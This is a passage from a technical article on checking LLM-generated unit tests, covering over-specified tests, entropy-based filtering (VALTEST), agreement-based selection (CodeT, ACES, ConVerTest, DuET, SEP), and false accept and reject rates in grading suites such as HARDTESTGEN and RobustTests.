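Tests 8 and 9 conflict. When they are run against the correct version of `top_k`, test 8 fails and test 9 passes, so test 8 is wrong. Test 10, which expects an empty list from `top_k(["a"], -1)`, also passes, although the specification doesn't cover negative k.

The reference's result for a negative k is an accident of how Python slices lists. If a tool ran the reference on `(["a","b"], -1)` and recorded the result, it would produce this test:

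```python
assert top_k(["a","b"], -1) == ["a"]
```

No programmer could derive this requirement from the specification, so the test is over-specified, as test 10 is.

An input validator would remove both tests, but a test can be over-specified even when its input is valid. Suppose the specification said only that `top_k` returns the k most frequent words, most frequent first, with no rule for ties. The buggy version and the reference would then both be correct. Test 9 would still pass on the reference, but it would be wrong because it would reject the other correct version.

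In such cases the test needs an oracle that accepts every permitted answer. For the specification without a tie rule, it could be this function:

```python
def acceptable(words, k, answer):
    counts = sorted((words.count(w) for w in set(words)), reverse=True)
    return (len(set(answer)) == len(answer)
            and [words.count(w) for w in answer] == counts[:k])
```

The function checks that no word appears twice and that the words in the answer have the k highest counts, in order. It accepts both `["a"]` and `["b"]` for the call in tests 8 and 9. Writing such a function takes more work than copying the reference's output, and the function can contain bugs of its own.

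A single reference implementation can't reveal over-specification, since the test agrees with it by construction. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest also running tests on alternative implementations that the requirements permit. A test that fails on any of them is wrong. This works only if the implementations make different choices where the specification leaves the behavior open. If one model writes several versions of `top_k`, they might all use a slice or `most_common`, and would then all return an empty list in test 10.

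A reference solution can also behave oddly. HumanEval's `vowels_count` function counts the vowels in a word, including "y" only at the end. The reference solution reads the last letter without checking that there is one, so it crashes on an empty string, and a generated test that expects 0 fails. The docstring doesn't specify a result for empty strings, but 0 is the natural answer, and most programmers would consider the crash a bug.

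### Flagging doubtful tests without a reference

Often there is no reference solution. A tool can then choose the expected answer by a vote among many sampled solutions, or it can look for signs that the model was uncertain when it generated the test. VALTEST, by Taherkhani and colleagues, takes the second approach.

A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. VALTEST records the five most likely candidates at each position and computes their entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

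H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log p<sub>1</sub> + … + p<sub>5</sub> log p<sub>5</sub>).

Suppose a model is writing the expected answer for `top_k(["b","a"], 1)`. If it gives "a" a probability of 0.98 and "b" 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 bits. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the entropy is 0.99 bits, and the model is almost equally likely to write either answer. In an example from the paper, GPT-4o wrote four tests for a function that finds the largest container between vertical lines. The expected answers had entropies of 0 and 0.1 in the two correct tests, and 1.3 and 2 in the two wrong ones.

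VALTEST uses only the tokens in the function's arguments and in the expected answer, ignoring punctuation. For each part, it computes the mean, maximum, minimum, sum and variance of the token entropies. A classifier that combines several standard machine-learning methods turns these ten numbers into a score between 0 and 1. VALTEST keeps tests that score at least 0.75. If fewer than three tests for a function reach that score, it adds the next best ones.

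The classifier learns from tests that the researchers labelled by running them on reference solutions, so VALTEST needs references for training but not for the functions it is later used on. Training on two sets of problems and filtering tests for a third worked about as well as training and filtering on the same set.

Four models wrote 10 to 20 tests for each function from its signature and docstring. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The last two columns are approximations derived from the published totals.

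| Problems | Tests before and after | Correct tests before and after | Wrong tests removed | Correct tests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3,157 → 2,512 | 83% → 92% | 66% | 11% |
| LeetCode | 9,047 → 5,651 | 75% → 94% | 85% | 22% |
| MBPP | 7,750 → 3,581 | 70% → 83% | 74% | 45% |

The mutation score fell by only one point on HumanEval and LeetCode and by four on MBPP, so most of the lost tests were redundant. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, benefited less. On HumanEval, VALTEST raised its share of correct tests from 63% to 77% but lowered the mutation score from 80% to 63%.

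Nearly all the useful information came from the expected answers. For GPT-4o on HumanEval, using features of the expected answer alone raised the share of correct tests from 83% to 91%, while using features of the arguments alone raised it to less than 85%. This makes sense because a model can choose between many good inputs, so uncertainty about which one to use doesn't indicate a mistake.

An alternative is to have a model reason step by step about whether each test is right. VALTEST did better than this in 11 of 12 comparisons, especially with weaker models, and it needs no further calls to the model. The exception was GPT-4o on HumanEval, where step-by-step reasoning did one point better. The comparison predates most reasoning models, which might do much better at checking tests. VALTEST requires token probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

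Filtering the tests also helped with writing code. Reflexion, an agent that revises its code according to test results, ran with the reasoning model o3-mini and used tests written by GPT-4o. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of Python problems, it solved 56% of the problems with the unfiltered tests and 67% after VALTEST had filtered them.

They also tried correcting the flagged tests with step-by-step reasoning instead of discarding them. On MBPP, this raised the mutation score from 78% to 86%, but the share of correct tests fell from 83% to 78%. For a suite that developers will keep, discarding flagged tests is probably safer, because each wrong test wastes their time.

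Entropy measures the model's uncertainty, so a filter based on it can miss wrong tests that the model generated with little uncertainty. On HumanEval, VALTEST missed 177 of GPT-4o's 522 wrong tests. It caught 68.5% of those where the model had misunderstood the function and 61.5% of those that the researchers attributed to an ambiguous or incomplete docstring. It missed the `vowels_count` test for an empty string, but caught a test that expects one vowel in "crypt", which contradicts the rule about "y".

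Over-specified tests are even harder to detect. VALTEST's training data labels a test as correct if it passes on the reference solution, so test 10 would count as correct. A model could also assign high probability to the empty list that test 10 expects.

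## Agreement between sampled solutions and tests

If a function has no reference implementation, a tool can sample many solutions and tests from a model and run every solution on every test. None of them is known to be correct, but correct solutions all behave alike on inputs that the specification covers, while incorrect ones can fail in different ways. A large group of solutions that behave alike and pass many tests is therefore more likely to be correct.

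CodeT, by Chen and colleagues, is the best-known version of this method, and newer systems are still compared against it. The solution it selects can then be used to check the tests, since any test that this solution fails is suspect.

### How CodeT works

1. Sample solutions from a model, given the signature and docstring.
2. Sample tests from the same model with a prompt that contains no solution.
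3. Run every solution on every test.
4. Put solutions that pass exactly the same tests into one group.
5. Multiply the number of solutions in each group by the number of tests they pass.
6. Return any solution from the group with the highest score.

The method is a relative of RANSAC, an older algorithm that looks for the hypothesis with the most support in noisy data. In Python, steps 3 to 5 take a few lines:

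```python
from collections import defaultdict

def rank_groups(solutions, tests, passes):
    groups = defaultdict(list)
    for s in solutions:
        passed = frozenset(i for i, t in enumerate(tests) if passes(s, t))
        groups[passed].append(s)
    return sorted(groups.items(), reverse=True,
                  key=lambda g: len(g[1]) ** 0.5 * len(g[0]))
```

The function `passes` runs one solution on one test. The exponent 0.5 takes the square root of the number of solutions, as Chen and colleagues did in their published runs.

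Suppose a model writes ten solutions to `top_k`, and the tests are 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Six of the solutions behave like the buggy version and four like the correct one. The table also shows the results if the model writes test 9 three times.

| | Six buggy solutions | Four correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 1, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 7, 9, 10 |
| Solutions × tests | 24 | 16 |
| √solutions × tests | 9.8 | 8 |
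| Solutions × tests, test 9 sampled three times | 24 | 24 |
| √solutions × tests, test 9 sampled three times | 9.8 | 12 |

With one copy of each test, the buggy group ranks higher on both scores. If a tool then used a buggy solution to check the tests, it would keep test 8 and drop test 9. With three copies of test 9, the groups tie on the plain score, and the correct group ranks higher on the square-root score.

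Chen and colleagues chose the square root because they think that passing more tests is better evidence than having more solutions that agree. For a HumanEval problem about removing vowels from a text, 41 solutions overlooked capital letters and passed 147 tests, while 31 correct solutions passed 170. The plain score is higher for the wrong group, by 6,027 to 5,270, but the square-root score is higher for the correct one, by 947 to 941.

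Tests that every solution passes can still affect the ranking. With three copies of test 9, the two groups would tie on plain score, but removing tests 1, 7 and 10 would put the correct group ahead by 12 to 6. Each test that both groups pass brings the ratio of their test counts closer to 1, so the number of solutions in each group matters more.

Over-specified tests can do more damage because they can split correct solutions into separate groups. Suppose two of the four correct solutions raise an error for negative k, which the specification allows. Those two fail test 10, so the correct solutions form two groups of two, with plain scores of 8 and 6, while the buggy group scores 24.

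### What CodeT achieved

The table compares CodeT with a single solution from the same model, code-davinci-002. CodeT chose from 100 solutions per problem on HumanEval and MBPP, 50 on APPS and 1,000 on CodeContests, a set of programming contest problems.

| Problems | Single solution correct | CodeT's choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 47.0% | 65.8% |
| MBPP | 58.1% | 67.7% |
| APPS, introductory | 27.2% | 34.6% |
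| APPS, competition | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| CodeContests | 0.7% | 2.1% |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 82% accuracy on the stricter HumanEval+ for a single solution from gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model.

On HumanEval, ranking groups only by their number of solutions gave 55.9%, and ranking them only by the number of tests passed gave 58.4%. For the weaker code-cushman-001, ranking by tests alone gave 29.9%, worse than the 33.5% from a single solution. That model's tests were poor, and agreement among the solutions made up for them.

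A selection method can find a correct solution only if the model has written one. With 1,000 attempts per CodeContests problem, code-davinci-002 produced at least one correct solution for 13.9% of the problems, and even then CodeT usually failed to pick a correct one.

One trusted example can help more than hundreds of generated tests. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues added one official input-output example to each problem statement and discarded the solutions that failed it. On introductory APPS problems, this raised the share of correct choices from 29.3% to 43.6%, and CodeT then raised it to 49.6%. On CodeContests, the example alone raised the share from 1.0% to 9.9%, but adding CodeT lowered it slightly to 9.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to poor generated tests.

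### Toxic tests

Chen and colleagues call a test toxic if at least one sampled solution passes it and the reference solution fails it. Test 8 is toxic if the pool contains a buggy `top_k` that passes it. A test that expects `["c"]` from `top_k(["b","a"], 1)` is wrong but harmless, because no plausible solution passes it, so it adds nothing to any group's score.

Incorrect tests do more harm when the sampled solutions contain the same mistakes. In the HumanEval experiments, models that wrote more accurate tests also wrote fewer toxic ones, and CodeT generally helped these models more.

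With code-cushman-001, CodeT chose a wrong solution for 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had also written a correct one. It chose correctly for about 73, so it failed on roughly 42% of the problems it could have solved. Chen and colleagues examined the 53 failures by hand and attributed 20% to issues such as ambiguous descriptions, untested corner cases and missing imports, and the rest to the model's failure to understand the problem.

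In one of the ambiguous problems, the direction in which to sort a list depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means the first value plus the last, but some solutions summed the whole list. Four of these wrong solutions passed 138 tests and ranked narrowly above three correct ones that passed 158.

Another problem requires the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The wrong solutions restart the running total whenever it falls below zero, which is the rule for finding the largest sum. The 16 wrong solutions passed 102 tests and the 7 correct ones passed 96, so no weighting of solutions and tests could have ranked the correct group first.

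### Do wrong solutions disagree?

CodeT assumes that the model samples solutions and tests independently, and that two wrong solutions rarely agree by chance. The samples are independent in the narrow sense that each comes from a separate request, but the model can misread a sentence in the same way across requests.

More samples do not cure this. Let p be the share of solutions with the tie-breaking bug, and suppose the other solutions are correct. Let c be the share of tests that pass on both versions, w the share that pass only on the buggy one, and r the share that pass only on the correct one. With N solutions and M tests, the buggy group wins if

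√(pN) × (c + w)M > √((1 − p)N) × (c + r)M.

N and M cancel, which leaves √p (c + w) > √(1 − p) (c + r). If 60% of solutions have the bug, the correct version has to pass at least 22% more tests than the buggy one to be chosen. Sampling ten times as many solutions and tests only reduces the effect of chance, so a model that often misreads the problem in the same way will choose the wrong group more reliably.

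In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how often models fail together, using solutions to 224 contest problems from twelve models in five programming languages. If two solutions fail F<sub>1</sub> and F<sub>2</sub> of T tests and their failures are unrelated, they should share F<sub>1</sub>F<sub>2</sub>/T failures on average. For example, two solutions that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average.

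The actual overlap was significantly larger than this for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary tests and for 71.8% on edge cases. Some of the overlap could arise because some tests are harder than others, so solutions with unrelated bugs fail the same ones. CodeT could still group such solutions together, because it compares which tests they pass and ignores whether their wrong answers match.

Nogueira and colleagues also simulated majority votes among the solutions. Groups of three and five achieved 43% and 44% of the improvement possible if the solutions failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, as in CodeT, the figures were 27% and 24%. In an experiment with human programmers, Knight and Leveson similarly found that programs by separate developers often failed on the same inputs, partly because the developers had interpreted an ambiguous specification in the same way.

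Sampling from several models helps somewhat, but it is unclear whether it will help more or less as models improve. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study failed in more distinctive ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for multiple-choice questions, where accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. Models from the same developer also agreed more often when wrong. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings could be right.

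### Getting more from the same results

Several methods keep CodeT's table of passes and failures and change only the score. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) interprets CodeT's score as a geometric mean of two estimates, one based on the solutions and one on the tests. A variant that uses a smoother measure of how similar two solutions are did consistently better than strict grouping, which makes sense because a single over-specified test can split a group of correct solutions.

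*SPARK* (2026) keeps CodeT's approach and breaks ties with measures of code quality. In the 24–24 tie above, those measures might well favour the buggy `top_k`, which is shorter and faster than the correct version.

In *ACES*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the tests different weights. They define a test's discriminative power as δ = α − β, where α is the share of correct solutions that pass the test and β is the share of faulty solutions that do. In the `top_k` example, δ is 1 for test 9, −1 for test 8, and 0 for tests 1, 7 and 10.

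Nobody can calculate δ without knowing which solutions are correct, so ACES estimates it for each test from the other tests. It sets one test aside, ranks the solutions by how many of the remaining tests they pass, and checks whether the solutions that pass that test rank higher than those that fail it. If they don't, ACES gives the test a weight of zero.

With three copies of test 9 and one of test 8, ACES drops test 8 and chooses the correct group. With one copy of each, both tests get zero weight and the solutions tie. If the model had written test 8 three times, ACES would drop test 9. The mathematical guarantee requires the average δ to exceed a margin, about 0.07 for 500 tests, so correct solutions must already pass noticeably more tests than faulty ones.

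Sun and colleagues tried ACES on solutions and tests from GPT-3.5. Its better variant chose a correct solution for 84.2% of HumanEval problems, 3.7 percentage points more than counting how many tests each solution passed. On HumanEval+, it chose a correct solution for 74.4% of problems, a gain of 4.9 points.

Better scoring may have limited benefit. Cai (2026), in *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection*, studied B4, which scores CodeT's groups by Bayesian probability using a simplified calculation. With the default settings, an exact calculation gave the same choice in all 6,456 comparisons. Cai concludes that any improvement has to come from better prior assumptions or new evidence. The `top_k` example shows why. If the specification had put tied words in order of first appearance, the six solutions would be right, but the table of passes and failures would be the same.

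### ConVerTest

Instead of rescoring the results, ConVerTest improves the solutions and tests before comparing them. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, designed it to produce a test suite when no code exists yet. It works in three stages:

1. The model writes test stubs, which contain the input and the call but no expected answer. It then completes each stub several times, and the tool keeps the most common version.
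2. The model drafts a solution, writes questions that probe the draft for mistakes, answers them, and revises the draft if it finds any. It repeats this to produce several solutions.
3. The tool ranks the solutions with CodeT's square-root score, takes one from the top group as a substitute reference, and discards every test that it fails.

For `top_k`, the first stage might settle the conflict between tests 8 and 9 by sampling the model's answer to `top_k(["b","a"], 1)` many times and sending only the more common answer to the third stage. If that answer were `["b"]`, test 9 would be removed before any solution could pass it.

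The table shows the share of tests that passed on the reference solution, for problems from the hard subset of BigCodeBench and from LBPP, a newer set of Python problems. The last column gives the share of correct tests that remained after the third stage.

| Problems and model | Plain prompt | After stage 1 | After stage 3 | Correct tests kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | 62% | 76% | 91% | 91% |
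| BigCodeBench, GPT-5-mini | 61% | 72% | 86% | 95% |
| BigCodeBench, Gemma | 35% | 51% | 90% | 90% |
| LBPP, Qwen3-Coder | 54% | 73% | 88% | 93% |
| LBPP, GPT-5-mini | 70% | 77% | 84% | 96% |
| LBPP, Gemma | 38% | 53% | 84% | 89% |

The third stage lowered the mutation score by no more than two points, so the tests it discarded wrongly were mostly redundant.

Agreement between solutions and tests seems to account for most of the tests' correctness. With plain prompts for both the code and the tests, followed by the third stage, 89% of Qwen3-Coder's LBPP tests were correct, about the same as for the full system. But those suites covered only 78% of lines, compared with 93% for the full system. The more careful generation therefore mainly improved coverage and kept the tool from discarding good tests.

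Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when several wrong solutions agree with each other. This failure affects a whole suite, because filtering tests against a buggy substitute reference has the same effect as filtering them against buggy code under test.

Researchers examined 100 invalid tests and found that the most common fault, present in 28%, was expecting behaviour that the specification did not request. They expect careful solutions to expose such tests by failing them. Test 10 would still survive if every solution happened to return an empty list for a negative k.

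### DuET

*DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses only the expected answer. Given a specification and an input, the DuET system obtains predictions of that answer in two ways. In the first, the model writes pseudocode, an informal outline of the algorithm, then translates it into a program, which DuET runs. In the second, the model writes pseudocode and works through it step by step in text, without running any code. DuET chooses the answer with the most votes, counting a method's votes double if all its predictions agree.

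Running a model's program and having the model work out the output by hand tend to fail for different reasons. A program with a small indexing error gives a wrong answer even when the plan behind it is right, while a model working by hand tends to make mistakes in long calculations. The table shows how often each method predicted the correct output on 76 LiveCodeBench problems, which Han and colleagues split by whether GPT-4 Turbo's program was right.

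| | Program correct | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | 100% | 39.4% |
| Working through pseudocode | 86.7% | 53.9% |
| DuET | 97.3% | 51.1% |

On a larger set of 442 problems, DuET predicted 81.1% of outputs correctly, compared with 75.5% for a vote among ten programs and 74.2% for a vote among ten direct guesses. DuET had twenty predictions to vote on, which may account for some of the gain. But a version that worked through program code without running it, instead of pseudocode, reached only 77.4%, so reasoning in pseudocode probably helped too.

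Han and colleagues then used the predicted outputs as tests to choose among 20 solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for easy LiveCodeBench problems. Without selection, 33.9% of solutions were correct. CodeT raised this to 54.2% and DuET to 57.4%, compared with 48.6% for tests whose expected outputs came only from running generated programs.

The weak result for generated programs is easy to reproduce with `top_k`. If six of ten programs have the tie-breaking bug, a vote among them on `(["b","a"], 1)` gives `["b"]`. The resulting test is test 8, which all six buggy solutions pass. The tests add little information because their expected answers come from the same kind of code they are supposed to check.

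DuET's second method reduces but does not remove this dependence, because the same model writes the pseudocode for both. Han and colleagues sample several versions of the pseudocode, which helps against occasional errors but not against a misreading that appears in most of them. The gains were also small on hard BigCodeBench problems with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, where DuET's choice was correct 25.3% of the time, compared with 24.0% without selection and 22.6% for CodeT.

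### Symbolic equivalence partitioning

Cho and colleagues compare the solutions directly, without generated tests. Their method, symbolic equivalence partitioning (SEP), uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values and records the conditions that lead to each result. A solver then looks for an input on which two programs differ. If it finds none within about 15 seconds, SEP treats the programs as equivalent and groups them together. It then selects a solution from the largest group.

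For the two versions of `top_k`, the solver would look for an input such as `(["b","a"], 1)`. But it could also return `(["a","b"], -1)`, which the specification doesn't cover, and two correct programs can give different outputs on such inputs. SEP therefore gives the solver any input limits stated in the problem. On LiveCodeBench, this raised the accuracy of the pairwise comparisons from 72.1% to 86.6%, but the final choice was correct about as often as before.

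Before comparing anything, SEP discards solutions that fail the examples in the problem statement. If the specification of `top_k` included the fruit list and its answer, `["fig", "pear"]`, this step would remove all six buggy solutions. The table gives average results for seven models with ten solutions per problem. The row without examples shows the average result minus the average drop that Cho and colleagues measured when they left this step out.

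| Selection method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One random solution | 75.4% | 56.5% |
| CodeT | 79.3% | 61.1% |
| SEP | 82.6% | 64.7% |
| SEP without the examples | 78.2% | 60.7% |
| A correct solution whenever one exists | 87.3% | 70.4% |

Without the official examples, SEP does about as well as CodeT, so most of its lead probably comes from those examples rather than from the symbolic comparison. SEP still needs less computation in some respects, because it makes no model calls beyond those that generate the solutions. For HumanEval+, its comparisons took about 21 minutes on an ordinary CPU, while generating CodeT's tests took about three hours on a high-end GPU.

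SEP also provides an estimate of how often wrong solutions outnumber correct ones. Cho and colleagues looked at 8,969 cases in which a model had written at least two correct solutions. In 505 of them (5.6%), the largest group was mostly wrong or SEP picked a wrong program from a mixed group. The rate is low, but the examples had already removed many wrong solutions. In the runs with ten solutions, leaving out the examples raised the number of cases where the largest group was mostly wrong from 35 to 64 on HumanEval+ and from 78 to 151 on LiveCodeBench.

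The solver finds inputs that SEP uses only to separate programs, but they would also make good tests. In one LiveCodeBench problem, two solutions gave 0 and 1 for the list 0, 0, −1. A developer who saw that six solutions return `["b"]` for `top_k(["b","a"], 1)` and four return `["a"]` could check the tie rule and overrule the majority.

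## Using generated suites to grade code

Developers can tolerate a few bad tests in a project because someone checks each failure and can delete a test that is wrong. Nobody does this when a suite grades code. A benchmark runs programs from many models on the same hidden tests and reports how many programs passed, and in reinforcement learning each verdict becomes a reward. In both cases a program usually has to pass every test.

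A grading suite also runs on a wider range of programs, which differ in behavior that the specification leaves open. An over-specified test that passes on the reference implementation can therefore reject many correct programs.

### False accepts and false rejects

Two rates describe how well a suite grades:

false accept rate = faulty programs that pass ÷ all faulty programs

false reject rate = correct programs that fail ÷ all correct programs

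The table shows how three suites grade three versions of `top_k`. The middle version also meets the specification, but it raises an error if k is negative.

| Suite | Correct version | Correct version with an error for negative k | Buggy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| tests 1 and 7 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| tests 1, 7 and 9 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| tests 1, 7, 9 and 10 | accepts | rejects | rejects |

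Adding test 9 removes a false accept. Adding test 10 creates a false reject, because the specification doesn't cover negative k.

Adding a test to a suite can turn a pass into a fail but never the reverse, so it never raises the false accept rate or lowers the false reject rate. Suppose the tests are independent, and each has a 10% chance of catching a given faulty program and a 2% chance of wrongly failing a given correct one. A suite of n tests then accepts the faulty program with probability 0.9<sup>n</sup> and rejects the correct one with probability 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>.

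| Number of tests | Faulty program accepted | Correct program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 18% |
| 20 | 12% | 33% |
| 40 | 1% | 55% |

If 98% of tests are right and errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests rejects a correct solution 33% of the time. In practice, wrong tests tend to concentrate in a few suites. The average false reject rate is then lower than 33%, but correct solutions to the affected problems always fail.

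If a program can fail up to two of the suite's 20 tests and still be accepted, the false reject rate falls from 33% to 0.7%, but the false accept rate rises from 12% to 68%. Removing wrong tests is a much better way to reduce false rejects.

Many studies report a different figure, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. It depends on the programs as well as the suite. If a share g of the programs is correct, and a and r are the false accept and false reject rates, it equals

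(1 − g)a / ((1 − g)a + g(1 − r)).

Suppose a suite accepts 10% of wrong programs (a = 10%) and rejects no correct ones (r = 0). If 90% of the programs it grades are correct, about 1% of those it accepts are wrong. If only 10% are correct, that share rises to 47%. The suite is therefore much less trustworthy on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

### HARDTESTGEN

He and colleagues designed HARDTESTGEN to grade solutions to programming contest problems, where a solution has to be fast as well as correct. GPT-4o produces up to three of the following four sets of inputs for each problem:

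- It writes ten small inputs itself, modelled on the examples in the problem statement.
- It writes a program that returns random inputs within the stated limits, and the system runs this program 20 times.
- If the answers fall into categories such as "Yes" and "No", it instead writes one generator per category, and the system runs each ten times. Random inputs might nearly all lead to "No", and a program that always printed "No" would pass.
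- It describes flawed solutions, such as slow brute-force ones, and writes generators for inputs that would defeat them. The system runs each of these ten times.

The last set catches programs that random inputs miss. In one problem, a walker moves right along a row of squares as long as the next square is no higher, and the task is to find the longest walk. A slow solution simulates the walk from every square. With random heights, each walk ends within a few steps, so the program finishes in time. On a row of 100,000 steadily descending squares, it takes far too long.

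The correct version of `top_k` would have the same trouble because it counts through the whole list once for every distinct word, which takes ten billion comparisons for 100,000 different words. The buggy version counts every word in a single pass. Rejecting the correct version for being slow would be fair only if the specification set a time limit.

After a validator has removed invalid inputs, HARDTESTGEN runs up to eight human-written solutions on the rest. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, it takes their shared outputs as the expected answers. For 25.4% of the problems, comparing outputs as text is too strict, so GPT-4o also writes a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent. One problem requires dividing two numbers to within 0.001. A correct program that printed ten decimal places failed the tests in TACO, an earlier dataset that compares text, but passed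 those from HARDTESTGEN.

The method produced tests for 26,600 of 32,500 problems, at an average cost of $0.23 each. For 6.6% of the problems, all the supposedly correct solutions were wrong, and for another 5.9% the agreement check removed every output.

He and colleagues compared the tests in their dataset, HARDTESTS, with those from TACO and CodeContests on 1,253 problems. Three models wrote ten programs per problem, and official tests or contest websites supplied the true verdicts. A separate comparison used human submissions to 800 problems. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty.

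| Programs written by | Accepted programs that are wrong: TACO | CodeContests | HARDTESTS | Correct programs rejected: TACO | CodeContests | HARDTESTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39% | 48% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 30% | 38% | 18% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 15% | 7% | 25% | 11% | 4% |
| people | 19% | 22% | 21% | 19% | 14% | 7% |

HARDTESTS had the lowest false reject rate in every comparison. It also let through the smallest share of wrong programs from each model, but TACO let through a slightly smaller share of wrong human submissions. This may be partly because HARDTESTS is especially good at catching slow programs, and 30% of the models' wrong programs exceeded the time limit, compared with 15% of the humans'.

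Removing parts of the method shows the trade-off from the previous section. With only the inputs GPT-4o wrote itself, 58% of the accepted programs from the smallest model were wrong. Adding the random and category generators lowered this to 35%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions lowered it to 21%. The false reject rate rose from 7.7% to 8.0% and then 8.3%. The rise is small because the expected answers came from human solutions that agreed with each other, so few of the extra tests were wrong.

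He and colleagues report false accept rates directly in only one experiment, which covers 165 problems and uses no trusted solutions. A model writes a slow brute-force program to supply the expected answers, since a slow correct solution is often easier to write than a fast one. The inputs are small enough for this program to handle, except for one very large input, which a candidate passes if it produces any output in time. With these tests, 17.7% of faulty programs passed and 2.2% of correct ones failed. With AceCoder, a method in which a model writes both inputs and outputs and another model's solution filters them, 32.5% of faulty programs passed and 2.6% of correct ones failed.

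### What better tests do for a trained model

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems. A program earned a reward of 1 for passing all the tests and 0 otherwise. They trained the model once with TACO's tests and once with their own, then tested both versions on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | One attempt is correct | At least one of ten attempts is correct |
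|---|---|---|
| before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| trained on TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| trained on HARDTESTS | 39.4% | 64.8% |

With ten attempts, the model trained on HARDTESTS solved nine more problems than before, while the one trained on TACO's tests solved one more. With a single attempt, the gain is about one point, too small to mean much on 105 problems.

After fine-tuning on its own solutions that passed the new tests, the model had a success rate of 60.0% with ten attempts, against 54.9% after fine-tuning on solutions that failed. But both kinds of fine-tuning lowered its success rate with a single attempt, from 38.5% to 36.0% and 34.0% respectively.

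A later comparison was less favourable. Zhang and colleagues, whose system RobustTests selects tests by clustering, trained the larger model Qwen3-32B with about 40 tests per problem from each of several methods. It scored 65.3 on LiveCodeBench with their reimplementation of HARDTESTGEN, 65.8 with tests that a model had written directly from the problem statement, and 68.4 with RobustTests. The model, the problems and the limit of 40 tests all differ from the earlier experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the benefit of better tests depends heavily on the training setup. Liang and colleagues point out that an improvement in the code that tests help to produce doesn't show that the tests are correct.

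### RobustTests and imperfect tests

RobustTests first prompts a model nine times per problem for subtly wrong solutions, with some prompts aimed at edge cases, some at hidden logical paths and some at special inputs. The model then receives the problem, a reference solution and a batch of the faulty programs, and writes tests that the reference should pass and the faulty programs should fail.

The system replaces the model's expected outputs with those of the reference solution. For `top_k`, this would turn test 8 into test 9, the reverse of what happens when a tool takes its expected outputs from buggy code. The system also drops any test that all the faulty programs pass, which would remove test 7.

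This filter doesn't remove wrong tests, which programs often fail. It would keep test 10 if the faulty programs included the version of `top_k` without `[:k]`. That version returns `["a"]` where test 10 expects an empty list.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of an invalid test from a problem about trees, which are networks without loops. The input gives the sum of each vertex's distances to all the others, and the program must find the edge lengths, which are all positive whole numbers. The invalid test is a chain of eight vertices, the first two of which have sums of 32 and 28.

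Moving from the first vertex to the second brings seven vertices closer by the length of the edge between them and moves one farther away by the same length. The two sums must therefore differ by six times that length. They differ by 4, so the length would have to be two thirds. Lengths must be whole numbers, so no valid tree has these sums. The validator had checked that the network was a tree and that the numbers were in range, but not that whole-number lengths existed. The reference solution rounded the length down to 0 and printed it, although the problem forbids a length of 0. This output became the expected answer, and the test rejected correct solutions from Qwen3-32B.

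The same calculation shows that another test, which the paper presents as an example of a corrected output, has an invalid input. The input is a chain of six vertices whose first two sums are 15 and 12, so the first edge would have to be three quarters long. Running a reference solution can correct a test's output, but it can't repair an invalid input.

The validators rejected about 30% of the generated tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the accepted tests by hand and found that about 10% were still invalid. If those mistakes were independent and each one failed every correct program, suites of 40 tests would reject 99% of correct programs. Training still improved the model, so probably either the invalid tests cluster on certain problems or many correct programs agree with the reference on impossible inputs.

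To limit the harm, RobustTests uses a graded reward:

- 1.1 if the program passes all the tests
- −0.1 if it passes none
- 0.1 × the share of tests passed in all other cases

A correct program that fails one invalid test out of 40 receives 0.0975, less than a tenth of the full reward, so partial credit makes up for little of the loss. The benefit is clearer when every attempt at a problem fails an invalid test. With rewards of only 0 and 1, all the attempts would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. With the graded reward, a nearly perfect program still scores higher than one that passes half the tests.

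The graded reward raised the LiveCodeBench score from 67.8 to 68.4 with the full set of filters. Without the validators, when more tests were invalid, it raised the score from 66.0 to 67.2. Partial credit can reward a program that always prints "No", since it passes every test where "No" is right. Keeping partial credit below 0.1 makes this much less attractive than solving the problem.

### Benchmark scores that are too high

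Better tests have also changed scores on published benchmarks. In 2023, EvalPlus extended HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests, according to *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The extended benchmark, HumanEval+, is harder to pass. Sun and colleagues' selection method, for example, scored about ten points lower on it than on HumanEval.

The recent audits concern SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. An agent receives an issue and the project's code and has to write a patch, a change to the code that resolves the issue. The benchmark grades the patch by running hidden tests from the developers' own fix. The developers wrote those tests to check one fix, so the tests may fail other correct fixes or pass wrong ones.

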